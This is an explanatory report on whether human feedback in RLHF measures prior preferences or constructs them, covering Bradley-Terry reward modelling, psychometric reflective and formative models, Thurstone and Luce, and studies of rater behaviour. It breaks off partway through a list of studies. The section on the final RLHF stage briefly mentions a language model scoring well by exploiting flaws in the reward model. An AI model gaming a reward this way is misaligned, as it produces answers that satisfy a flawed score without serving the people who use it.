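# Is human feedback an effect of prior preferences or a construct of its own?

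## How ratings become a training signal, and what a measurement model is

Human feedback means people's judgments of an AI system's outputs, such as which of two answers is better, how good an answer is on a scale, or whether it is harmful. Developers use these judgments to train language models and to compare one model with another. The usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rests on the assumption that each judgment is a somewhat unreliable sign of a preference that existed before anyone asked. Psychometrics, the field that studies how to measure attributes such as intelligence or extraversion, calls this a reflective measurement model. The rival is a formative model, in which the measurements make up the thing measured.

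In PRISM, a public dataset of people's conversations with language models, someone asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model, Flan-T5-XXL, answered "Jacob Zuma". Another, GPT-4, named Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and added that political positions can change and that it is wise to check a recent source. The person rating the answers preferred GPT-4's. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey of the method for statisticians, uses this judgment to define its notation, which includes the prompt, the preferred answer and the less preferred one, but not the rater's reason for choosing.

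### From a choice to a training signal

Most later work follows the pipeline that OpenAI built for its InstructGPT model, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to prompts. The team trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked four to nine model outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so this was an efficient way to collect many choices in one sitting.

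Other developers ask the question differently. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a five-point scale that allows a tie and an eight-point scale that forces the rater to lean one way. Before training, developers commonly discard the strength of the preference and keep only which answer the rater preferred. Both answers may be wrong, but the developer still learns from the rater's choice which is less wrong.

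The comparisons then train a reward model, a second neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Ouyang and colleagues made theirs from a language model with 6 billion parameters by replacing its last layer. Raters never supply such numbers themselves, so the developer needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

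P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the hidden scores of answers A and B, and the left side is the probability that a rater picks A. If the scores are equal, that probability is 50%. If A scores 1 higher than B, it is 73%, and if A scores 2 higher, it is 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 2 and 1 imply the same choices as scores of 102 and 101. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the answers written by the contractors had an average score of zero.

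Training uses the formula in reverse, to estimate scores from choices. For each comparison, the developer computes the probability that the current scores give to the rater's choice, and takes its negative logarithm as a penalty. Suppose the rater chose the Ramaphosa answer and the reward model scores it 1 above the Zuma answer. The predicted probability of that choice is 0.73, so the penalty is about 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the penalty would be about 1.31. Training adjusts the network to lower the average penalty over the whole dataset. Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor judge most comparisons, for reasons of cost. A figure like 73% is therefore an extrapolation from many other prompts and answers, rather than the share of a large group of raters who preferred one answer in this pair.

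In the last stage, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The developer subtracts a penalty from the score that grows as the language model drifts from its starting point, because a model that drifts far can produce answers that score well through flaws in the reward model. Raters take no part in this stage, so their choices affect the language model only through the scores. The method worked well for its time. InstructGPT's raters preferred the outputs of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

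Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but drops the separate reward model. It replaces that model's score with the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the model in training and its probability under a fixed reference model, multiplied by a constant. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, which introduced the method, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state its underlying assumption openly: human preferences are "assumed to be generated by some latent reward model".

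### Where human feedback remains in 2026

A good deal of reinforcement learning now needs no raters. If a program can check the answer, as with a maths problem or a piece of code, the check can serve as the reward. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers used only automatic checks, because every prompt in their training set had a test and a reward model would only have added noise. Developers can also combine the two kinds of reward. In experiments for *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), some runs used a verifier on the maths prompts and a reward model on the chat prompts.

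Human judgment is still used where no test can check the answer. Lambert's lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data* gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each written by a different chatbot. A reader can prefer either poem, though there is no correct answer. For such domains, *JudgmentBench* (2026) lists two dominant kinds of supervision: pairwise preferences and rubrics, which are lists of criteria for scoring an answer.

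AI judges have taken over part of this work. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) used AI feedback to train for harmlessness and human comparisons to train for helpfulness. But AI judges often depend on human judgments themselves. The judges in *RRC* (2026) were trained on HelpSteer3, a set of 40,500 comparisons with written human comments. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) trains one model to write rubrics and another to apply them, and rewards both for reproducing the ranking of answers in preference data. *Rufus-Air* (2026) includes an RLHF stage that uses an existing open reward model and no new human labels.

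The amount of fresh human feedback used in the leading models is not public, and Lambert writes that the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. Companies still pay for human judgment. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, October 2026) reported that recruiters who supply AI labs with professionals to teach and grade models were advertising that rate for attorneys. Lambert reports that Arena, which ranks models by asking people to choose between their answers, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million the same year.

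### Latent variables, indicators and constructs

A reward model, roughly like a personality test, uses something observable to estimate something unobservable. In psychometrics, the *construct* is the attribute that a measurement is meant to capture, such as helpfulness or dominance. An *indicator* is an observed score that gives information about the construct or forms part of it, such as an answer on a questionnaire or a rater's choice between two outputs. A *latent variable* is an unobserved quantity that the researcher infers from the indicators using a model, such as the scores r_A and r_B in the Bradley-Terry formula. A *measurement model* specifies how the latent variable and the indicators are related, including which of them depends on the other.

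*The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) illustrates the two main kinds of measurement model. Dominant people tend to agree with questionnaire items such as "I would make a good military leader" and "I try to control others" because they are dominant. The attribute causes the answers, which makes this a *reflective model*. Socioeconomic status, by contrast, is computed from income, education and neighbourhood, so a higher salary raises a person's status and not the other way round. Here the indicators cause or make up the construct, and the model is *formative*.

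We can tell the two models apart by imagining a change in only one indicator. If someone misreads the item about military leaders and ticks the wrong box, their test score is slightly off, but they are no less dominant. A raise, by contrast, does increase someone's socioeconomic status, because that status isn't something separate from indicators such as income. The next section gives the equations for both models and covers the long dispute over whether formative models count as measurement at all.

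RLHF is usually described as reflective. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarizes the common abstraction, in which one answer to a given prompt has a fixed probability of beating another, and disagreement among raters is noise around that probability. But the formula that turns comparisons into a scale does not require this reading. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) applies the same formula to political texts and other material, and notes that the hidden score can stand for "ability", "preference" or something else depending on the context.

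### Three things a rating might measure

A rating could measure at least three things: the quality of the answer, the preference of this particular rater, or the preference of some population. In the South African example the three probably coincide, because Ramaphosa is the right answer, this rater preferred it, and most people would too. With the goldfish poems they can differ. A rater may love a poem that most readers would pass over, and it is unclear whether there is a fact about the poem's quality that either the rater or most readers could get right.

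An ordinary test involves a person who has the attribute being measured, items that each elicit one response, and an instrument, which is the whole set of items with its instructions. Each candidate account of human feedback assigns these roles differently.

| What the rating measures | Who or what has the attribute (the "person") | What yields a single response (the "item") | The instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
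| Quality of the answer | The answer | One rater, judging it | The panel of raters and its guidelines |
| This rater's preference | The rater | One pair of answers to a prompt | The set of comparisons, with wording and interface |
| A population's preference | The population | One sampled rater, asked to choose | The sample and the question put to it |

The rater's role changes from row to row, from measuring device to object of measurement to member of a sample, and what counts as a mistake changes with it. Suppose a rater believes that Zuma is still in office and picks his name. As a measure of quality, that choice is wrong, and a developer should correct it or outweigh it with other ratings. As a measure of what this rater preferred at that moment, it is accurate, even though it rests on a false belief. In a survey of the population, it counts as one vote like any other, provided the sampling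 was fair.

Writers on RLHF often switch between these candidates within a page. Liu and colleagues introduce the reward as an unobserved quantity that measures the quality of a response, and elsewhere describe the reward model as an approximation of human preferences. Ouyang and colleagues are more careful than most. They say they aligned their model to their contractors, to themselves (because they wrote the instructions and settled edge cases in a chat room), and to the customers whose prompts they used. They do not claim to have aligned it to humanity at large.

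The choice of candidate has practical consequences, which Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes. A developer who wants evidence about facts should recruit people who know the subject, and can reasonably treat agreement among them as a good sign. One who wants to know what a community thinks needs a representative sample and has no reason to expect agreement. Instructions matter just as much. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) largely let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Under the "prescriptive" approach in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), raters instead apply one belief that the guidelines spell out, so a disagreement means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines were poor. The resulting dataset may not show which of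 these two approaches was used.

### The question and three answers to it

Choosing a candidate does not settle the direction of dependence. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) breaks the standard picture into three assumptions: each person has a preference about the response, the task captures it, and combining the judgments of people who disagree recovers the true signal. Much of the recent debate concerns only the third assumption. This report starts earlier, by asking whether human feedback is the effect of a preference that existed before the question was asked, or whether asking and answering help create what the reward model then estimates.

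One view holds that raters already have preferences and that their ratings are noisy effects of them, so better data and better statistics bring the developer closer to those preferences. A second view holds that raters often form a preference while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. That preference may well cause the rating even though it did not exist a minute earlier. A third view holds that the ratings, together with the rule for combining them, define the standard they are said to measure, much as income and education make up socioeconomic status. On this view, there is no prior fact about which the ratings could be wrong.

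## The dispute in psychometrics over reflective and formative measurement

### The reflective equation

Psychometricians write the reflective model with one equation for each indicator:

x_i = λ_i η + ε_i

Here x_i is the score on indicator i, such as one answer on a dominance questionnaire. The latent variable η (eta) is how dominant the person is. The loading λ_i (lambda) is how strongly the indicator responds to η. The error ε_i covers everything else that affects the answer, such as a misread question. The model normally assumes that the errors are unrelated to η and to each other.

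These assumptions fix how the indicators correlate. Put every variable on a standard scale, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. To get the correlation between two indicators, multiply their equations together and take the average. Every term that contains an error averages out to zero, and η² averages to 1, so only the loadings remain:

corr(x_i, x_j) = λ_i λ_j

Three items with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 therefore have correlations of 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. An item's squared loading is its reliability, the share of its variance that comes from η. The three reliabilities here are 64%, 49% and 36%. A total score is more reliable than any of the three items because their errors partly cancel. The usual estimate of its reliability is Cronbach's alpha, which equals k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r) for k standardised items with an average correlation of r. For these three items, r is about 0.487 and alpha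 is about 0.74.

A researcher observes only the correlations and must infer the loadings from them. With three items, the square of the first loading is 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64. But three correlations are only enough to estimate the three loadings, not to test the model. A fourth item makes a test possible. If its loading is 0.5, its correlations with the others are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30, and the products 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.42 × 0.40 all equal 0.168. If real data depart from this pattern by more than chance can explain, a single latent variable with independent errors can't fully account for the correlations.

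The model also implies that the correlations vanish among people with the same value of η, a property called local independence. Among equally dominant people, those who think they would make good military leaders are no more likely than the rest to say that they try to control others. Because every item responds to the same attribute, the items are interchangeable. Dropping the weakest of the three lowers alpha from 0.74 to 0.72, but the test still measures dominance.

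### The formative equation

In the formative model the construct is on the left-hand side:

η = γ_1 x_1 + γ_2 x_2 + γ_3 x_3 + ζ

or, for any number of indicators, η = Σ γ_i x_i + ζ. Each γ_i (gamma) is the contribution of one indicator, and ζ (zeta) is the part of the construct that the indicators leave out. There is a single residual, attached to the construct, where the reflective model has a separate error for each indicator.

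This equation does not constrain the correlations between the indicators. If income, education and neighbourhood were uncorrelated in some society, alpha would be zero, but a researcher could still compute socioeconomic status from them. Dropping an indicator is more serious than in a reflective model. Bollen and Bauldry (2011), in *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, give the example of social interaction, measured by time spent with friends, family, coworkers and strangers. Without time spent with friends, the total measures something else.

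Several textbook rules for choosing indicators therefore fail for formative ones. High correlations between items, which psychologists usually want, make the separate weights in a formative model hard to estimate. Covering every facet of a construct is essential in a formative model and much less important in a reflective one, where each item measures the same thing. Another common rule, that items should correlate more strongly within a construct than across constructs, can fail even for reflective items. Two items that each load 0.5 on one attribute correlate at 0.25, while two items that each load 0.9 on different attributes correlate at 0.65 if the attributes correlate at 0.8. A total score also can't simply replace η, since the two correlate at about 0.86 in the three-item example.

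But low correlations don't prove that a set of indicators is formative. The indicators may just be badly written reflective items, as Edwards points out in *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement* (2011).

A more basic problem is that the formative model's weights are not identified, meaning that no amount of data on the indicators alone can determine them. A researcher could give income a weight of 0.9 or 0.1, and no observation would contradict the resulting η. Adding indicators doesn't help, because each has its own unknown weight. To identify the weights, the researcher has to add at least two reflective measures that η affects, directly or through other constructs. For job performance, Edwards suggests adding general ratings, such as "overall, this employee performs the job well", to the measures of particular facets.

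These outcomes determine the weights because the indicators can affect the outcomes only through η. Suppose income and education are uncorrelated, and income has twice the weight of education. Then income must be twice as strongly related as education to every outcome that η affects. Franke, Preacher and Rigdon (2008) call this a proportionality constraint and conclude that nobody can justify a formative construct without considering its outcomes. If income matters most for one outcome and education for another, no single η can transmit both effects.

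### Causal indicators, composites and covariates

Researchers use "formative" to mean different things. *Depicting patient-reported outcome measures within directed acyclic graphs* (2025) describes a formative construct as completely determined by its indicators, which would make ζ zero. Bollen and Bauldry think much of the dispute comes from this ambiguity, and distinguish three kinds of variable that can appear on the right-hand side of the equation.

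*Causal indicators* fit the definition of the construct and have real effects on it. They need not be its only causes, so ζ remains in the equation. *Composite indicators* are the components of a score, and they need not belong to one concept. Their coefficients are chosen or calculated weights, and ζ is zero. *Covariates* are variables such as age, which may affect the construct or distort the estimates but do not measure the construct.

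Bollen and Bauldry's running example is perceived health among 483 respondents to the General Social Survey, a survey of American adults. They treat a hospital stay in the past year as a causal indicator because it probably changes how healthy people feel. People's rating of their own health and their satisfaction with it are reflective indicators, because feeling healthier raises both. Age, sex and race are covariates. Bollen and Bauldry classify the variables with the same kind of thought experiment as the earlier one about the misread questionnaire item and the raise, and they say that no definitive statistical test can replace it.

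Composites require no such causal assumption. A researcher might combine age, sex and race into one "demographic" score just to compare their joint effect with that of education. *The Puzzling Unidimensionality of DSM-5 Substance Use Disorder Diagnoses* calls formative models "measurement by fiat" because an analyst or an authority decrees which criteria make up the construct, as with professional accreditation. That description fits composites well but causal indicators badly, because nobody can decree that a hospital stay makes people feel less healthy.

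A composite can also contain error even though its formula is exact. Kruasom (2026) notes in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* that the ingredients may be unreliable. If someone misreports their income, for example, a status score calculated from it will be wrong.

### Does a reflective model require a real attribute?

Borsboom and colleagues argue that using a reflective model commits a researcher to the existence of the attribute. The η in the equations is a mathematical symbol, and a person's computed score is usually a weighted sum of their answers. If that sum is an estimate, it must estimate something in the world.

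An operationalist would answer that there is nothing beyond the sum. But then a test made of items *a* and *b* measures something different from a test made of *b* and *c*, simply because the items differ. It would make no sense to ask whether all three items measure the same attribute, or to use adaptive tests, which give people different questions and score everyone on a common scale.

Borsboom and colleagues also argue from the possibility of error. Suppose John scores higher than Jane on an intelligence test. According to the theory behind the test, Jane may still be more intelligent, and a psychometrician can calculate the probability of this error. But nobody can be mistaken about who is more intelligent unless there is a fact of the matter. A strict constructivist, who thinks that the attribute exists only in the researcher's mind, should therefore speak of determining a score instead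 of estimating it.

Borsboom and colleagues see a reason to write η as the source of the answers, rather than as their summary, only if differences in the attribute come before differences in the answers. They don't specify how long before, so a preference that a rater forms seconds before choosing an answer would qualify.

A model of ability can fit data well even when no ability produced them. If people toss coins and a researcher treats each toss as an answer to a test item, the results perfectly fit the Rasch model, a standard model for ability tests, yet no ability explains the number of heads. The model also concerns differences between people, and it may fit a population but few of its members. The data can support "If Einstein had been less intelligent, he would have scored lower" only as a comparison between Einstein and other people, not as a claim about what went on in his head.

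Peterson sets out an empiricist reply in *Methodological empiricism and the choice of measurement models in social sciences*. It starts from the philosopher Hood's 2013 objection that a reflective model is a hypothesis, which researchers can test without believing. Hood still thought that researchers must accept that evidence could justify believing such hypotheses, and that they must believe abilities exist in order to estimate them. Peterson thinks researchers need only believe that the model is empirically adequate, meaning that it agrees with the observations.

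Peterson's main argument is that different models can fit the same data. With 1,200 answers to a questionnaire about psychological needs at work, a model with twelve items and a model with only six both pass the usual tests of fit. Peterson argues that if good fit justified believing a model to be true, researchers would be justified in believing two incompatible models. This example is weaker than it looks, because both models have the same three factors and a realist expects a good subset of the items to measure the same needs as the full set. Borsboom and colleagues themselves give a better example. The correlations that support five continuous personality traits would equally support a division of people into six types, which is a very different claim about personality.

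The empiricists seem right that a researcher can fit a reflective model, and make good predictions with it, while remaining agnostic about η. But a researcher who remains agnostic can't consistently say that a person's answers are wrong, or that better questions would bring the score closer to the person's true position. Both claims assume that the person has a true position, which the equation alone doesn't justify.

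### The case against formative measurement, and the defence

Edwards had earlier treated formative measurement as potentially viable, but by 2011 thought researchers should abandon it. Bollen and Diamantopoulos replied to seven common criticisms, most of which Edwards had made, in *In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators: A Minority Report* (2017). They argued that critics tend to confuse causal indicators with composites, argue in a circle, and blame formative indicators for problems that affect all indicators.

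Edwards's most fundamental objection is that a cause must be distinct from its effect, so if income is part of socioeconomic status, it can't also cause it. This is a good objection to causal claims about composites, but it doesn't apply to causal indicators. A hospital stay, for example, can change someone's perception of their health without being part of that perception. Critics also say that a formative construct doesn't exist apart from its indicators. This is true of composites by definition, but applying it to every formative construct assumes that they are all composites.

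Edwards also points out that a score in a dataset isn't the thing it records. People's actual income might raise their status, but the income they report does not. Reported income contains errors because people misremember or want privacy, yet the formative equation has no error term for it, which biases the weights. Edwards proposes adding a latent variable for actual income, with reported income as its reflective indicator, and letting actual income affect status. This improves the model but keeps the formative arrow from income to status, so on this point the two sides are closer than the title of his article suggests.

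Formative indicators often cover several dimensions, which Edwards considers a liability. He compares such a construct to a survey question that asks for a single rating of an employee's task performance, dedication and helpfulness to colleagues. Nobody can tell what a middling answer means. Knowing the weights doesn't fully solve this, because each indicator's variance also matters. If three uncorrelated indicators have equal weights and variances of 1, 1 and 9, the third supplies 82% of the variance in their sum. Again the objection is strongest against composites. Divorce and job loss are different events, but both can add to a person's exposure to stress, which may still be one thing.

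The most persistent objection is *interpretational confounding*, in which the construct that comes out of the analysis differs from the one the researcher defined. Suppose one study estimates socioeconomic status from its effect on house size, and another from its effect on vocabulary. The first will probably weight income most heavily and the second education, so the two studies will measure different things under the same name. Howell, Breivik and Wilcox, in *Reconsidering Formative Measurement* (2007), considered this risk particularly relevant to formative models.

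Bollen (2007) disagreed in *Interpretational Confounding Is Due to Misspecification, Not to Type of Indicator*, arguing that unstable coefficients mean the model is wrong. If the indicators really cause a single latent variable, and the rest of the model is right, their coefficients should be stable whichever outcome the researcher uses, apart from chance and changes of scale. Howell and colleagues replied in *Is Formative Measurement Really Measurement?* (2007) that researchers usually cannot detect such errors in practice or distinguish them from interpretational confounding.

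Bollen and Bauldry later suggested that the two sides had been discussing different things. Composite weights can legitimately change with the outcome, because a researcher may choose them to predict it, but the coefficients of causal indicators should stay the same. This distinction explains much of the disagreement, but a researcher with one set of outcomes still cannot tell whether another set would have changed the weights. A researcher who tries another set and finds a large change knows that the construct is unreliable.

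Critics also object that formative indicators often violate the proportionality constraint. But reflective models have a similar constraint. If η is the only link between the indicators and everything else, an outcome's correlations with the indicators must be proportional to their loadings. An item with a loading of 0.8 should correlate twice as strongly with the outcome as an item with a loading of 0.4. Bollen and Diamantopoulos's complaint about shared problems is fair here.

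Their remaining criticism is that researchers should set formative weights in advance instead of estimating them. This is often sensible for a composite, since fixed weights keep the score's meaning the same across studies. But it would be a mistake for causal indicators, because the size of an effect, such as that of a hospital stay on perceived health, has to be estimated from data.

The defence works when the indicators are distinct from the construct and affect one identifiable thing. When the construct is only a name for a combination of indicators, Edwards recommends dropping it from the model and studying the indicators jointly. A construct's name alone rarely shows which case applies. Kruasom notes that "resilience" can refer to a personal disposition, a set of resources, an index or a property of a whole system, and that good statistical fit does not establish the direction of causation.

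### Measures as constructed summaries

Tyler VanderWeele, an epidemiologist at Harvard, thinks both models are usually wrong because they assume a single underlying quantity. *Constructed measures and causal inference* (VanderWeele, 2020) distinguishes the basic form of each model from a structural form. The basic reflective model describes only how the indicators relate to η. The structural form adds that the indicators relate to everything outside the model only through η. Researchers can't infer this extra claim from a good fit for the basic model, so they need a separate statistical test for it.

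VanderWeele's main example is social integration, an index that adds up scores for marriage, close friends, community groups and attendance at religious services. Among 76,362 women in the Nurses' Health Study, the most integrated quarter had a 21% lower rate of new heart disease than the least integrated quarter, after adjustment for age, income, blood pressure and other factors. But when the researchers looked at the four components separately, only religious attendance had a clear association. Women who went more than once a week had an 18% lower rate, while the estimates for the other components showed little difference. If integration were one quantity through which all four components affected the heart, each should have shown an effect in proportion to its weight. He acknowledges that the association with religious attendance may have other explanations, but the pattern is hard to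 reconcile with a single cause.

In VanderWeele's alternative, a complicated reality gives rise to the indicators, and researchers then combine the indicators into a measure. Even one indicator can hide a lot of variation, because religious services differ in length, content and what they require of people, and some marriages are much better than others. The formative model is right that people construct the measure from indicators, but wrong to treat that measure as the reality that has effects. The reflective model correctly puts reality before the indicators but wrongly reduces it to one number. VanderWeele applies this argument even to intelligence, the classic example of a reflective construct.

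A constructed summary can still support a weaker causal claim. Suppose people who score 8 have less heart disease than people who score 7. VanderWeele interprets the difference as the result of an imaginary experiment. One group receives living conditions drawn at random from those of people who score 8, and the other receives conditions drawn from those of similar people who score 7. The score then stands for a mixture of conditions, and the difference in disease is an average over that mixture. This interpretation holds only if the researcher has accounted for anything else that affects both the conditions and the disease. It also gives little guidance on what to change, because nobody knows exactly which conditions are in the mixture.

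A few examples from health research can't establish VanderWeele's claim that the relevant causes are "almost always" multidimensional, and some attributes may turn out to have only one dimension. But his view explains why the same construct can look reflective in one questionnaire and formative in another. For example, researchers often measure life satisfaction with several similar questions about life as a whole, and the answers correlate well. They can also measure it by asking separately about work, family, health and money and adding up the answers. VanderWeele advises defining the term before writing either set of questions, and afterwards checking how each question relates to the outcomes of interest.

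## The view that ratings are noisy effects of a prior preference

The mathematics behind the reflective view of human feedback comes from psychologists who studied inconsistent judgments long before anyone trained a language model.

### From handwriting to reward models

There is no ruler for the excellence of handwriting, but people can say which of two samples is better. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone worked out how to turn such choices into a scale. He started from the fact that an observer who sees the same two samples twice may choose differently each time. Thurstone supposed that each sample makes an impression of excellence, that this impression varies from one occasion to the next, and that the observer picks whichever sample makes the stronger impression at that moment. The distance between two samples on the scale is then

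S_1 − S_2 = z √(σ_1² + σ_2² − 2rσ_1σ_2)

Here S_1 and S_2 are the impressions that the two samples most often make, σ_1 and σ_2 are the standard deviations of those impressions, and r is the correlation between them. The value of z is the point on a standard normal curve where the area below it equals the share of times the observer picks the first sample. If the impressions vary independently with the same standard deviation σ, and the observer picks the first sample 75% of the time, then z is 0.67 and the first sample is 0.95σ above the other.

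Thurstone meant his law of comparative judgment for one observer who judges each pair many times. He extended it to groups in which each person judges each pair once, but he considered this safe only if the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular features of the samples. He then used the group version in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, on a topic where such prejudices are hard to rule out.

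In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce reached almost the same predictions without mentioning impressions. His choice axiom implies that each option has a positive value v, and that the probability of choosing an option from a set is its v divided by the sum of all the values in the set. If two poems have values of 3 and 1, a reader picks the first 75% of the time. Adding a third poem with a value of 2 lowers the probabilities of picking the first two to 50% and 17%, but the odds between them stay at 3 to 1. For pairs, Luce's rule is the Bradley-Terry formula, with v equal to e^r.

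Yellott (1977), in *The Relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, explains how the two approaches connect. Give each answer a fixed hidden utility r, and add a random error ε whenever someone judges it. The rater picks A if r_A + ε_A is greater than r_B + ε_B. Thurstone gave the errors a normal distribution. Suppose that they are independent and follow an extreme-value distribution instead, in which the probability of an error below x is exp(−e^(−x)). Such an error equals −log Y, where Y is an exponential waiting time, like the time until the next click of a Geiger counter. The rater then picks A if

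r_A − log Y_A > r_B − log Y_B

or, after rearranging, if

Y_A / e^(r_A) < Y_B / e^(r_B)

Each side is now the waiting time for a random event, and the two events occur at average rates of e^(r_A) and e^(r_B). The rater's choice depends on which event happens first. An event with three times the rate of another comes first three times out of four. In general,

P(A over B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

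which is the Bradley-Terry model.

Pairwise choices reveal little about the shape of the errors. Suppose A beats B 75% of the time, and B beats C 75% of the time. Bradley-Terry predicts that A beats C 90% of the time, and Thurstone's model, which assumes normal errors, predicts 91%. Yellott proved that some other distributions match the Bradley-Terry predictions for pairs exactly, but only the extreme-value distribution still matches them when people also choose among three options.

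Economists call this framework random utility theory. The economist Daniel McFadden used it to forecast ridership on BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system, before its trains began running. He projected half as many passengers as BART did, according to Access Magazine (2016), and actual ridership was close to his figure. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes standard reward modelling as fitting a random utility model to raters' choices.

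### What the derivation assumes

On the reflective view, each answer must have a utility for the rater before any error is added. Lambert describes the model this way, treating observed preferences as "a noisy reflection" of underlying strengths. Thurstone, by contrast, called his own scale "at best an artificial construct" and defined it as the spacing that gives the impressions a normal distribution. The reflective view adds that the utility existed before the choice and helped produce it.

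The errors must also be independent of each other and of the answers' content. An error that adds the same amount to both answers cancels out, as when a rater in a generous mood likes both goldfish poems more than usual. But an error that depends on content doesn't cancel. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. The "Jacob Zuma" answer had no caveats and the correct answer had two, so a liking for confidence would lead many raters to prefer the wrong answer.

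The standard formula also assumes that all raters share one scale. Liu and colleagues point out that it gives a choice the same probability regardless of who is judging. If raters want different things, fitting the reward model also resolves their disagreements, which is why *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the formula a social-choice assumption.

### The case for a prior preference

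A reward model that had learned only noise would predict new choices no better than guessing, which is right 50% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested the models on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the new group's choices, compared with 72.4% for the contractors they were trained on. Two contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so the models did nearly as well as another contractor would have. The groups must share something that the models learned. It could be a shared preference, but a shared liking for long or confident answers would explain the result equally well.

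The view can also explain why raters are inconsistent. Suppose a rater picks poem A over poem B three times in four. In the Bradley-Terry model, A's utility is then 1.1 higher than B's, a real preference but weak compared with the errors. If we ask this rater twice, we get the same answer only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), which is not much better than chance. But if we ask five times, and the errors are independent, the majority favours A 90% of the time. Unstable ratings therefore count against the view only if weak preferences have been ruled out as the cause.

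It also explains why more raters help. Suppose several people score the same set of answers. In one person's scores, 40% of the variance comes from a preference that everyone shares, and 60% comes from errors that are independent across raters. Averaging the scores of k raters leaves the preference unchanged but divides the error variance by k. The share of variance due to preference is then

40 / (40 + 60/k)

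With five raters, the error falls from 60 points to 12, and the share rises to 40/52, or 77%. It approaches 100% as the number of raters grows.

Now suppose that 20 of the 60 points are an error that all raters share, such as a liking for confident answers. Averaging can't reduce this part, so the share becomes 40 / (40 + 20 + 40/k). With five raters it is now only 59%, and adding more raters can't raise it above 67%.

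| Number of raters | Preference share, all error independent | Preference share, 20 points of error shared | Share suggested by agreement, 20 points shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 77% | 59% | 88% |
| 20 | 93% | 65% | 97% |
| No limit | 100% | 67% | 100% |

The last column shows why a developer may not notice the problem. Shared error makes raters agree just as a shared preference does, so any two raters' scores correlate at 0.60. A developer who attributes all of that agreement to preference will estimate the share at 88% for five raters, when it is actually 59%. Recruiting more raters makes the developer more confident without revealing the shared error. Finding it takes outside evidence, such as questions with known answers.

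### Giving each rater parameters

Some raters are more careful or better informed than others. A common extension gives each rater j a rationality parameter β_j:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β_j (r_A − r_B)))

If A's score is 1 higher than B's, a rater with a β of 2 picks A 88% of the time, and a rater with a β of 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. A rater with a β of 0 is guessing. The reward model can learn more from the choices of reliable raters. Liu and colleagues consider a single number per rater restrictive, because the same person may be reliable on some kinds of prompt but not others. Some researchers therefore let β vary with the type of prompt or the rater's background.

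A larger problem is that β can't represent a difference in taste, because every rater with a positive β tends to favour the same answer. A rater who prefers the other answer and picks it every time would need a negative β, as if they were reliably mistaken.

Hierarchical models avoid this by giving each rater separate utilities, which vary around a population average. The model keeps a rater's estimates close to the average when the rater has made only a few choices, and relies more on those choices as they accumulate. These models still assume a prior preference but give up the common scale. The developer also has to decide whose utilities to train on. Liu and colleagues list an average, a subgroup's utilities and an individual's utilities among the possible targets.

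### How raters get from preferences to choices

Two people can want the same thing and still choose differently because they compare the options in different ways. Most researchers respond by changing their model of how raters choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead tried to get raters to choose the way the model assumes.

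Participants learned a game in which a delivery vehicle loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 points for reaching its goal. They then compared pairs of short paths. They could compare the paths by *partial return*, the total number of points earned along the path, or by *regret*, how far the moves fell short of the best possible decisions. Winning a lottery, for example, gives a higher return than losing, but buying the ticket was a bad decision either way.

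The researchers ran three studies:

- **Displaying the numbers.** The interface showed 39 people the partial return of each path and 43 people its regret, while a control group of 42 saw neither. Both displays moved choices towards the matching model (p < 0.01), although nobody told participants to use the numbers.
- **Training.** Groups of ten learned to calculate one of the two quantities, and both groups' choices moved in the intended direction (p < 0.01). In a follow-up, people trained on the delivery game judged paths in a space game. The training carried over for partial return but not for regret, perhaps because regret was tiring to calculate.
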